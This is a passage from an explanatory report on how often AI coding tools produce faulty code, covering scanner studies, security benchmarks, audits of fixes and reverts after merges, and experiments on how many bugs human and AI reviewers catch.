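This is why the 60% can't be compared with Qodo's "one in five". A developer who calls a suggestion wrong or misleading usually means that it does something it shouldn't. Pylint would flag a working function for one unused argument but pass a function that adds a discount instead of subtracting it. It also flagged most of the human-written Python functions.

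The scanner figures also leave out some failures that any developer would notice. DeepSeek returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python descriptions. The researchers recorded these cases separately because an empty answer contains no code for a scanner to flag.

In Java, PMD flagged 34% of the human-written functions, 35% of ChatGPT's, 70% of DeepSeek's and 27% of Qwen's. Qwen had the highest share of flagged functions in Python but the lowest in Java, so a single scanner rate for "AI code" would hide differences between models and languages.

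### The 2026 successor

Improta and colleagues kept the Python and Java results and added 280,518 functions in C, with OpenAI's gpt-oss in place of ChatGPT. The scanner Clang-Tidy flagged 46% of the functions written by humans, 42% of those by gpt-oss, 49% of those by DeepSeek and 46% of those by Qwen. The most common warning about the human code was about functions with two neighboring arguments of the same type, which a programmer could swap by mistake, though some of C's standard functions also have such arguments.

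The researchers did not check whether the functions worked as described. That would have required tests for nearly 800,000 functions, and no such tests exist.

All these models were well behind the best available by 2026, so the researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from May of that year, on 600 tasks. They chose these from tasks on which at least two of the earlier models had each received three or more warnings, including at least one of the same kind. Scanners flagged ordinary defects in 65% of Claude's functions and 64% of the human versions. In Python and Java, Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones, unlike those of the older models.

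Claude's code had few of the unused arguments found in the older models' code, but about the same share of its functions drew a warning. The selection of difficult tasks explains much of this, since the human code for these tasks also drew more warnings than usual. The share would probably be lower in a random sample of Claude's code.

### Scans for vulnerabilities

Security warnings also vary in seriousness. Cotroneo and colleagues ran the security scanner Semgrep on the same functions and found at least one possible vulnerability in 5.6% of the human-written Python functions and in 5.7% to 8.0% of each model's. The gap was wider in Java, where Semgrep flagged 3.0% of the human-written functions and 6.1% to 19.6% of each model's. But 62% of the findings in DeepSeek's Java code were about sensitive information in log files or leftover debugging code, which may or may not help an attacker.

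In C, by contrast, Improta and colleagues found possible vulnerabilities in 8.9% of human functions and 6.7% to 9.4% of AI functions, and the human code had more findings in the most serious categories. Many of these were risks of writing past the end of a block of memory, a well-known danger in the language. On the 600 difficult tasks, Semgrep flagged 30% of Claude's functions and 23% of the human ones, though the difference was clear only in Python.

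Veracode, a company that sells security scanning, reports much higher rates. It tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks, and they introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). A year later, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average failure rate of 44%. The best model in that round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, failed 32% of the time, which is higher than the 28% Veracode (2025) recorded for GPT-5 Mini.

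The choice of tasks explains much about these numbers. In Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), each task is to write a function that could be written securely or insecurely. The request doesn't mention security, and Veracode's own scanner judges the result. The tasks cover four weaknesses, and the pass rates in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) differ greatly between them.

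| Weakness | What goes wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | The code uses an insecure method to scramble data | 13% |
| SQL injection | A visitor's text becomes part of a database command | 17% |
| Cross-site scripting | A visitor's text becomes part of a web page and can run as code there | 85% |
| Log injection | A visitor's text can create false entries in a log | 88% |

With the same models and scanner, a test of only the first two weaknesses would have given a failure rate of about 15%, and a test of only the last two would have given about 87%.

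Most coding requests don't offer a choice between a secure and an insecure method. If one request in twenty did, and a model failed 44% of those, it would introduce one of these vulnerabilities in about 2.2% of all requests (5% × 44%). Nobody knows whether one in twenty is realistic, and a model can also introduce vulnerabilities that the test doesn't cover. But the calculation shows how much the failure rate on selected tasks can differ from the rate in a developer's ordinary work.

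Veracode's averages are also slightly inconsistent. It reports average pass rates of 52% for general-purpose models and 51% for models specialized in coding, so the average across both groups can't be 56%. The 56% presumably covers a different set of models or tests. Veracode also has an interest in a high failure rate, since it sells tools to find and fix these faults. It didn't report how human programmers would do on its tasks.

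The lack of progress is still informative because models got much better at writing working code over the same period. However, Veracode tested models on their own, without the scans and repairs that some agents carry out before anyone sees their code.

In a smaller experiment with such repairs, Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave Claude models 26 Python prompts built around known weaknesses. Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, flagged about 46% of Claude Opus 4.8's first drafts. After the model revised its code using the scanner findings and other security advice, they flagged about 30%. But 18% of the repairs introduced a new kind of finding.

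### Public files that credit an AI tool

An audit of published code examines files from real projects rather than answers to tasks invented for a study. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for files containing phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". They collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, then removed 586 in which the phrase was not in a comment. CodeQL found at least one recognized security weakness in 861 (12.1%) of the remaining 7,117 files.

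The 12.1% is therefore the share of all files. Surikov cites it in a sentence about Python, where it is easy to mistake for the Python rate. The rate was 16.2% for Python files credited to ChatGPT and 18.5% for those credited to Copilot. The corresponding rates for JavaScript were about 9%.

The same scan would have given a much more alarming result under a different definition of a fault. CodeQL flagged 46% of the files, but more than half of those produced only recommendations, most of them about unused code.

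The study has no human baseline, and it is uncertain how much of the code an AI tool wrote. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything after the comment crediting the tool as AI-generated. In half of the affected files, the first weakness was more than about 43 lines below that comment, so a person could have written that part. They also suspect that students and less experienced developers are overrepresented among people who credit ChatGPT in a comment. ChatGPT accounted for over 90% of the files, and any version available by February 2024 is long out of date.

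### Issues per pull request

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared AI code with human code in its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025). It examined 470 pull requests from open-source projects and counted an average of 10.83 issues per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one, a ratio of about 1.7.

CodeRabbit couldn't confirm who had written each pull request, so it looked for signs of an AI co-author and assumed that people had written the rest. A developer who pastes code from a chat window may leave no such sign, so the human group probably contained some AI code. If AI code does have more issues, this would have made the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

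CodeRabbit also counted the issues itself, using its own categories, and it gains customers if teams believe AI code needs more review. A count by independent reviewers who didn't know who wrote the code would be stronger evidence. But CodeRabbit's interest could explain the gap only if its method treated the two groups differently.

An average of 10.83 issues per pull request is not an error rate, because it doesn't measure what share of pull requests or suggestions were faulty. The average would be about 11 if ten pull requests had 11 issues each, or if nine had one issue each and the tenth had 99, but a developer would have a very different experience in the two cases. A pull request can also contain hundreds of suggestions, and an issue can be a crash or an unclear name.

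The average also isn't adjusted for length. If the AI pull requests were 68% longer than the human ones, both groups would have the same number of issues per line. A team might still care about the total, because longer changes are harder to review, but it wouldn't show that the AI tool made more mistakes per line.

### Fixes after the merge

A later fix is better evidence of a real fault than a scanner warning, because somebody thought the problem was worth correcting. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed pull requests that popular open-source projects had merged in the first half of 2025 or shortly before. For each one, they looked for a later pull request described as a fix that changed at least one of the same files and was merged within 30 days.

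By that loose definition, a fix followed 20.9% of the agents' pull requests and 14.7% of the human ones. Many of these fixes had nothing to do with the earlier change, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge whether each one corrected a fault from that change. A researcher checked 60 of the fixes the model had confirmed and found it was right about 54.

Under this stricter definition, the rates fell to 3.68% for agents (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% for people (95 of 4,063). Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The gap is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

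The 3.68% figure counts only bugs that were merged, then noticed and fixed within a month through a separate pull request. It leaves out bad suggestions that developers rejected, faults that the agent or a reviewer corrected before the merge, and bugs that nobody had yet found. The error rate per suggestion could therefore be much higher.

Review could explain some of the difference between agents and people. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. If people check agents' work less carefully, more of its bugs will go unnoticed, even if agents and people make the same number of mistakes.

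In contrast, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found little evidence that AI-labeled pull requests introduced more bugs than others. It compared pull requests by the same author in the same month. After an AI-labeled pull request, the author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which faulty code shouldn't cause. Developers who used AI were apparently just busier, and accounting for this reduced the difference in bug fixes to 0.3 points, well within what chance would produce.

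That comparison was coarse because the researchers couldn't see whether the fix touched the same files, and they didn't count fixes by other people. The two studies therefore don't directly contradict each other, but the second is a good reason to distrust any study that simply counts fixes after AI changes.

### Reverts and surviving code

A revert completely undoes an earlier change. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted 1.1% of commits by Claude Code, 32% less often than human commits. They reverted 1.38% of commits by OpenHands, an open-source agent, 34% more often than human commits. These ratios imply human rates of about 1.6% and 1.0%. The two human rates differ more than the two agents' rates do, so the choice of projects matters a lot.

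The researchers also looked at which commit came directly before a human bug fix in the same file. AI agents wrote that commit less often than their share of all commits would predict. This is weak evidence in the agents' favor, since an earlier commit may have introduced the bug.

Scanner findings can also remain in code after it is merged. Liu and colleagues (2026), cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that 22.7% of the scanner findings that agents introduced were still in the latest version of the code. This figure is a share of the findings, not the share of AI code that was faulty. Some of the findings will have been harmless, and developers may have left them in for that reason.

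Other researchers measure how long lines of code survive before somebody changes them, and their results conflict. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) summarizes two of these studies. In one, human lines lasted longer than those of every agent studied. The other found no significant difference overall, but more bug-fixing changes to the agents' lines.

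Rahman and colleagues tested how much of this disagreement comes from the methods. They ran 88 analyses of 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and almost no method reversed this. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, people changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. That fell to 3 of 22 when the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together.

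The second approach is more convincing because a developer who rewrites a 500-line file has made one decision, not 500 separate ones. How researchers identify bug fixes also matters. They found signs that people changed Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code only when they used simple keyword rules, which agreed poorly with human judgment.

Code survival is a poor measure of errors. Developers change correct code when requirements change, and faulty lines can stay unchanged for years if the bug is subtle or the project is abandoned.

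### Why the two groups of changes differ

An ideal comparison would give the same tasks to people and AI tools at random. Follow-up studies can't do that, because developers choose which tasks to give an agent.

The easiest difference to see is the size of the change, which can bias a comparison in either direction. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, a sample of OpenHands commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects. But *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI were smaller than human ones and touched fewer files. The bias may be large, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' pull requests with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a confirmed fix.

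AI and human commits also differ in timing and the kind of work involved. Developers were less likely to commit AI code in the month before a release, when mistakes do more harm. If they also keep agents away from the most delicate code, a low revert rate partly reflects their caution. In a company that gives agents its dullest and messiest repairs, the work itself could instead push the revert rate up.

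The type of project can create a gap in fix rates between equally reliable agents and people. If changes to new apps need more fixes whoever writes them, and agents do more of their work on new apps, agents will have the higher fix rate. Comparing changes within the same project removes this problem. Comparing the same author's work, as the company study did, removes some of the differences in skill and work habits, but the tasks can still differ with either method.

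### The measured figures

The rates below count different items, so a higher rate in one row doesn't mean worse code than in another. Rows with several AI rates list OpenAI's model first, then DeepSeek, then Qwen.

| Source | Item counted | Definition of a fault | Who or what judged | AI rate | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotroneo and colleagues | Python function | Any warning, style rules excluded | Pylint | 39%, 61%, 62% | 55% |
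| Cotroneo and colleagues | Java function | Any warning, style rules excluded | PMD | 35%, 70%, 27% | 34% |
| Improta and colleagues | C function | Any warning, style rules excluded | Clang-Tidy | 42%, 49%, 46% | 46% |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | Python function | Possible vulnerability | Semgrep | 8.0%, 8.0%, 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Cotroneo and colleagues | Java function | Possible vulnerability | Semgrep | 8.2%, 19.6%, 6.1% | 3.0% |
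| Improta and colleagues | C function | Possible vulnerability | Semgrep | 9.4%, 9.1%, 6.7% | 8.9% |
| Improta and colleagues | Function for a difficult task, by Claude Opus 4.8 | Any warning, style rules excluded | Pylint, PMD and Clang-Tidy | 65% | 64% |
| Improta and colleagues | Function for a difficult task, by Claude Opus 4.8 | Possible vulnerability | Semgrep | 30% | 23% |
| Security Today on Veracode, 2025 | Test task with a secure and an insecure solution | Vulnerability | Veracode's scanner | 45% | None |
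| Veracode, 2026 | Test task with a secure and an insecure solution | Vulnerability | Veracode's scanner | 44% | None |
| Surikov | First draft for a prompt about a known weakness, by Claude Opus 4.8 | Any security warning | CodeQL and Bandit | 46% | None |
| Schreiber and Tippe | Public file that credits an AI tool | Recognized security weakness | CodeQL | 12.1% | None |
| CodeRabbit | Pull request | Issue of any kind | CodeRabbit | 10.83 issues each | 6.45 issues each |
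| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull request | Confirmed fix within 30 days | AI model, checked by people | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | Merged pull request at one company | Any bug fix by the same author within 7 days | Classification of pull requests | 5.3 points above other pull requests | Other pull requests; no clear gap after allowing for busier authors |
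| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Claude Code commit | Later revert | Project history | 1.1% | About 1.6% |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | OpenHands commit | Later revert | Project history | 1.38% | About 1.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Scanner finding that an agent introduced | Still in the latest version | Scanner | 22.7% | None given |
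| Rahman and colleagues | Merged line of code | Any later change, faulty or not | Project history | No single rate; supervised agents' lines tended to last longer | Human lines in the same projects |

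## How many bugs human reviewers find

Developers' estimates leave out bugs they never noticed, and so do audits of later fixes. To measure how many bugs people overlook, researchers give them code with known bugs and calculate the share they report, called the detection rate.

Some of the known bugs are real mistakes from a program's history, and others are seeded, meaning that the researchers planted them. The choice of bugs matters a lot, because reviewers will find more of them if they are easy to spot. Participants usually know they are supposed to look for faults, so they may read more carefully than on a normal working day. If a reviewer reports a real bug that the researchers didn't know about, the researchers may count it as a false alarm.

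### Human-written code

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) had 74 people look for faults in four small programs. Forty-two were students at the University of Maryland, and 32 were professionals who wrote satellite software at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total, at least 19 of which the original programmers had made.

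Each participant checked three programs, using a different method for each. With one method, they read the code and compared it with the specification, a written description of what the program should do. With the other two, they ran the program, either on inputs chosen from the specification or on inputs chosen so that every line of code would run.

On average, participants found 50% of a program's faults. Individual results ranged from 0% to 100%. The standard deviation was 27 points, so finding 25% or 75% of the faults was not unusual. Expertise explained little of this variation. Among the professionals, the most expert group found 5.0 faults per program, the middle group 4.2 and the least expert 3.9.

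On average, the professionals also estimated that they had found 75% of the faults, when they had found 50%. Estimates by those who had read the code correlated fairly well with their actual results (0.79), but estimates by those who had chosen inputs from the specification had no relation to theirs.

People who run a program can still miss faults that are visible in its output. The inputs participants chose made 68% of the faults visible, but participants reported only 70% of those. One fault was a misspelled error message, "word to long". In 73% of the sessions where people ran that program, the message appeared and the tester didn't report it. Some may have noticed the misspelling and decided it wasn't worth mentioning.

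Security reviews are no more reliable. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily better at it. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a detection rate alone overstates the skill of a reviewer who flags everything.

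### Errors in AI answers

The best-known figures for AI output are several years old. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow and checked its answers against the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources. They found at least one error in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

The 52% covers answers with any false or confused statement, not just those with faulty code. The most common problem, at 54%, was a conceptual error, such as explaining the benefits of a programming technique to someone who had asked how to use it. Errors in the code itself accounted for 28%. If these are shares of the incorrect answers, as the paper implies, about 15% of all the answers contained faulty code (0.52 × 0.28). Only 2% of the code errors were in syntax. Nearly all the rest were wrong logic or misused libraries,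 which are harder to spot than syntax errors.

The 52% figure is out of date because the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. The second half of the study is about the people reading the answers, who have changed less. Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, rated ChatGPT's answers and human answers to up to eight questions. They could search the web and run the code, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time.

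Kabir and colleagues also report that participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and that 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. That high share at least partly reflects how many of the answers were wrong to begin with. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the experiment were wrong, so someone choosing among them at random would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time.

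The 61% is a rough figure because it comes from only twelve people. Programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and Murali caught fewer incorrect assertions, 49%, but they judged single lines of code while the students judged whole answers, so the gap doesn't show that either group was better. The three experiments that measured an average detection rate span four decades, and their averages fall between 49% and 61%. The narrow range is partly luck, since different bugs would have given different rates, but the results make a detection rate near 100% hard to believe.

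### A lost cent

An AI tool might suggest the following Python function to a developer who asks for code to split a restaurant bill equally.

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    """Split a bill equally and return each person's share in cents."""
    share = total_cents // people
    return [share] * people
```

The `//` operator divides one whole number by another and drops the remainder. For a bill of 90 cents and three people, the function returns 30, 30 and 30, which is right. For a bill of 100 cents, it returns 33, 33 and 33, which is one cent short. With seven people, the total can be up to six cents short.

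A reviewer reading quickly is unlikely to catch this. The name and description match the request, and `//` looks like the careful choice because ordinary division would charge each person 33.333 cents. Each line is correct in itself, but the function lacks a line to handle the remainder, so the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

A quick test is also likely to miss the bug, because people who write a test by hand want an answer they can work out in their heads, and 90 is easier to divide by three than 100. A random total would probably reveal the bug, since two thirds of all totals leave a remainder when split among three people. Even a test with 100 passes if it only checks that everyone pays the same amount. A better test adds up the shares and compares the sum with the bill.

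Handing out the leftover cents one at a time fixes this and gives 34, 33 and 33. Whether the original was a bug depends on its purpose. It could be acceptable in a phone app that shows friends roughly what they owe. In a company's accounts it is a bug, because the payments have to add up to the invoice, and nobody might notice it until they try to balance the books at the end of the month.

### What the code doesn't show

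Researchers and developers have proposed several reasons why people miss bugs in AI code, some with much better evidence than others.

One reason reviewers miss errors is that AI output looks good. Seven of the twelve participants in Kabir and colleagues' study said they had believed incorrect answers because the answers were logical, comprehensive and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relation between knowing the topic and overlooking errors. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study also became more confident, but not more accurate, when they read an incomplete explanation.

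Both results are about the text around the code. Tidy code with sensible names may well have the same effect, but this is not yet established. The effect would matter most when a name is misleading. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites an analysis of Codex-generated code that found names indicating the wrong algorithm, duplicated blocks and irrelevant helper functions.

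The evidence is stronger for unstated requirements. A reviewer can't notice that code breaks a rule if she doesn't know the rule and the code gives no hint. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which each of five Python functions contained one planted bug. In one set of functions, the bugs broke conventions of particular trades. For example, an aircraft may need maintenance when it reaches either a set number of flying hours or a set number of flights, but the planted bug made the program wait for both. The program still runs, and requiring both would seem reasonable to anyone outside aviation.

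The reviewers in these experiments were AI models, and their detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much of the rule could be guessed from the code. The models had a chance of catching the bug in a function that taxed all income at one flat rate, because the arithmetic looks suspicious to anyone who has heard of tax brackets. Human reviewers without the relevant knowledge have no more information than the models had, though on a real team they can ask a colleague.

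Newer models often seem to produce bugs that come from requirements the task left incomplete, or from code that does something slightly different from what the task meant. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) collected about 200 bugs each from DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 on 148 difficult Python tasks, and many were of these two kinds.

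If the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, they can repeat its mistake, as they could have in Leith's project. For a 100-cent bill, such a test might expect three shares of 33 cents, which leaves one cent missing. A reviewer who sees that the test "splits an uneven bill" has passed will probably move on. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research and industry reports, concludes that AI-written tests often compile and pass but detect faults less well than human-written ones.

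That review also cites a Meta project in which an AI tool measurably improved only 11.5% of the test classes (groups of tests) it worked on, while 73% of its accepted recommendations reached production. This is weaker evidence than the review suggests, because the 11.5% measures how often the tool produced a useful addition, and the remaining classes may have been hard to improve.

Reviewers may make things worse by relying on such tests. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when the change was labelled as machine-written. This is sensible if a person wrote the tests independently, but if the machine wrote both, the tests are the part most likely to repeat the code's wrong assumptions.

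### Volume, reliance and attention

AI tools let developers produce code faster than colleagues can read it, so reviewers may have too much to check. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews*, an older industry article, reports that defects found per line dropped sharply when reviewers looked at more than 200 lines at a time. The article interprets this as reviewers becoming less effective. Large changes might also contain fewer defects per line, for instance because many lines are repetitive, but that is unlikely to explain a sharp drop.

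Complex code has a similar effect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision. Developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. A reviewer who struggles to follow a function has little basis for objecting to a change, and accepting it is the easiest way to finish.

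Fatigue is another plausible cause, but none of these experiments tracked how detection rates change over a long day of reviewing. It is also uncertain how many more bugs reviewers would find with more time. Basili and Selby found no relation between the hours people spent on a program and the number of faults they found, perhaps because people who were stuck also took longer.

Another factor is reliance, which means accepting the tool's work because it usually turns out fine. Saarland University (2025) reported on a study that compared pairs of programmers with programmers working with an AI assistant. Those with an assistant were more likely to accept suggestions without examining them critically, and according to the researcher Sven Apel, they "assumed the code would work as intended". This doesn't show how many bugs got through as a result.

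Reviewers may become even less attentive as the tools get better. Suppose a reviewer checks 40 suggestions a day. If 20% are faulty, she has eight faults to find every day and learns to expect them. If 0.5% are faulty, she has one to find each working week. After several days of finding nothing, she may well start skimming, and then she catches a smaller share of the bugs just as the remaining ones become harder to anticipate.

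Code reviewers plausibly pay less attention when errors are rare, but the experiments don't resemble that situation. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers that Kabir and colleagues used were wrong. If attention does drop, such experiments overstate how many errors people catch in everyday work with a reliable tool. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites research on "rising approval and declining scrutiny" in human review of agents' code, which would be consistent with a drop in attention. But approvals should also rise if the code improves, and reading good code less closely can be a reasonable use of limited time.

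### Whether AI bugs are harder to spot

Many developers believe that AI makes different mistakes from people, and that its mistakes are easier to miss. One developer interviewed by Khojah and colleagues thought that linters (code scanners) and tests catch most human errors, but that AI code might pass those checks and "still be logically wrong". But a test manager in the same study expected more logical errors from people and more untidy code from AI, and therefore paid less attention to the AI code.

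There is some evidence that bugs in AI code differ from human ones. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* cites Tambon and colleagues, who described ten patterns of AI bugs that differ from human bugs. It also reports that Codex's bugs had much in common with human ones. But a different bug isn't necessarily harder to find, as calls to invented functions show.

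A fair test of whether AI bugs are harder to find than human bugs would give the same reviewers real examples of both in similar code, without telling them which were which. None of the experiments described here did that. Kaufman and Murali used only AI-written assertions. Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers that the people asking had already accepted, so the human answers had few errors to overlook. In the experiments that come closest, researchers show everyone the same code and change only the label saying who wrote it. These experiments measure what people do when they believe AI wrote the code, not how hard AI bugs are to find.

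People often respond to worries about AI bugs by saying that reviewers check AI code more carefully, a claim that label experiments address. In a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 61% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. If they had unresolved doubts, 44% said they would block approval of an AI pull request, compared with 19% for a human one.

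Khojah and colleagues had 32 practitioners review four Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and Copilot existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Participants looked at the same passages for longer when the passages had this label. The difference was about 5 seconds on a passage that normally took 15, and about 15 seconds (60% more) on one of the more complex passages. It was negligible on very short passages.

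However, the participants didn't read the labeled code in finer detail. Short eye jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, and the researchers found no credible difference in jump length. Several participants said that they had reviewed AI code more thoroughly, but they had mostly just looked at it for longer. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score how many of them the participants found, so the extra time may or may not have helped them find more.

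The best evidence that labeling code as AI-written helps reviewers comes from *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), in which 28 participants had to check and fix code written by Copilot. Those who knew an AI model had written it did better, searched through the code more and tended to have a higher mental workload. *Plausible Is Not Enough* identifies the participants as students, who may gain more from a warning than professionals who are already suspicious.

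Two much larger experiments found no effect from labels. Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported difference between revisions labeled as human and as AI in their experiment with 385 developers. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code. Each piece came with a note on whether its author had used AI. The note made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left.

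The same engineers did rate identical code as lower in quality and less secure when its author had a junior job title, so they weren't ignoring all information about authors. But the researchers didn't ask each participant whether they had seen the note about AI, so some may not have read it.

Butler and colleagues also found, without planning to, that some engineers left no comments when commenting was optional, even on code with planted bugs. The researchers then required at least one comment. They counted comments, not bugs found, but a reviewer who says nothing about code with four bugs has presumably either missed them or not bothered to mention them.

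These studies may disagree because AI code has become ordinary. Nearly all the Microsoft engineers (98%) used AI to write code themselves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers may stop noticing a label once nearly every change has it. If so, a warning that helped students in 2024 might do little for professionals in 2026.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers on real projects exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments about AI-written code than about human-written code. The reviewers may have been more careful with the AI code, or it may have needed more corrections.

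Recognizing AI output doesn't ensure that readers notice its errors. In a study by Kabir and colleagues, participants correctly identified which of two answers came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, but overlooked 39% of the incorrect answers.

The claim that AI bugs are harder to spot is therefore unproven. It is quite likely true of bugs that remain after an agent runs its tests, since the tests remove the easy ones, but careful human programmers also run tests before asking for a review. The claim also isn't needed to explain why developers underestimate error rates, since professionals at NASA missed half the faults in short programs that people had written.

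### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer finds half the bugs, a second one might seem to halve what is left. Two reviewers who each find 50%, independently of each other, would together find

1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 75%.

Some bugs are hard for everyone, so real reviewers' results aren't independent. Suppose half of the bugs are easy, with each reviewer finding 90% of them, and half are hard, with each finding 10%. Each reviewer still finds 50% overall. Two reviewers together find 99% of the easy bugs but only 19% of the hard ones, which averages 59%. The second reviewer adds 9 percentage points, instead of the 25 they would add if their results were independent.

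Some faults are much harder to find than others. Basili and Selby's participants found about 65% of the faults in calculations but only 34% of those in how pieces of code connect. A second reviewer should therefore help more if their knowledge differs from the first reviewer's. An accountant who can barely read Python might notice a lost cent before three programmers do, if somebody shows her the output for a bill that doesn't split evenly.

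More reviewers also raise more false alarms. Kaufman and Murali's programmers caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones. If two such programmers worked independently and their team rejected every assertion that either objected to, it would catch 74% of the incorrect assertions but also reject 45% of the correct ones. If the team rejected only the assertions that both objected to, it would reject 7% of the correct ones but catch only 24% of the incorrect ones. Reviewers can also discuss their disagreements, which should work better than either rule.

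Running extra tests doesn't tire anyone, and a test that compares the output with the right answer doesn't depend on anyone noticing a misspelled word on a screen. Liu, Xia and colleagues found that more tests exposed twice as many failures in GPT-4's HumanEval code. But somebody has to know the right answer. A thousand tests of the bill-splitting function are useless if whoever wrote them assumed the shares should always be equal.

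### AI reviewers

AI tools can now review code too, and some find bugs that people and older scanners had missed. *Vibe Coding* quotes the developer Daniel Stenberg as saying in February 2026 that more than a hundred issues found with AI analysis tools had been fixed in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Stenberg added that the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix".

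The filtering matters because most code is fine. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 60% of faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Among 200 changes, ten of them faulty, it would flag six faulty changes and 19 sound ones. About three quarters of its warnings would be wrong, and a developer used to dismissing them might also dismiss the six correct ones.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. The AI suggestions that weren't adopted weren't all false alarms. Some will have been correct but too trivial to bother with, and people may find it easier to ignore a program than a colleague. The adopted AI suggestions made the code longer and more complex than the adopted human ones did.

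False alarms may be much rarer in a carefully designed system. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, compared four ways of running an AI reviewer on code with planted defects. One made no wrong claims about the code out of 178, and another made one out of 94. But the experiment had only eight cases, and claims about the same case aren't independent, so Kwon declines to conclude that the true rate of wrong claims is below 1%. An improvement in detection would have been statistically significant only if at least six cases improved and none got worse.

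An AI reviewer is also least useful when it lacks the same information as the AI author. In the experiments with trade conventions, researchers tried four models from three families, and some bugs still went undetected. Another company's model may catch bugs that the first one misses because of its training, but no model can look up an unwritten rule. For the restaurant bill, adding the sentence "The shares must add up to the total" to the request would probably help more than adding another reviewer.

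## Calculating a true error rate from what developers notice

Developers miss some bugs and reject some sound code, so the share of suggestions they mark as faulty usually differs from the share that are faulty. A developer who knew how often she made each kind of mistake could calculate the true error rate from the share she marked as faulty.

### The noticed rate

Let *e* be the true error rate per suggestion, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound suggestions she wrongly marks as faulty. Out of all suggestions, a share *e* are faulty, and she notices *d* of those. The remaining 1 − *e* are sound, and she objects to *f* of them. Her noticed rate *n* is the sum of the two:

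*n* = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*.

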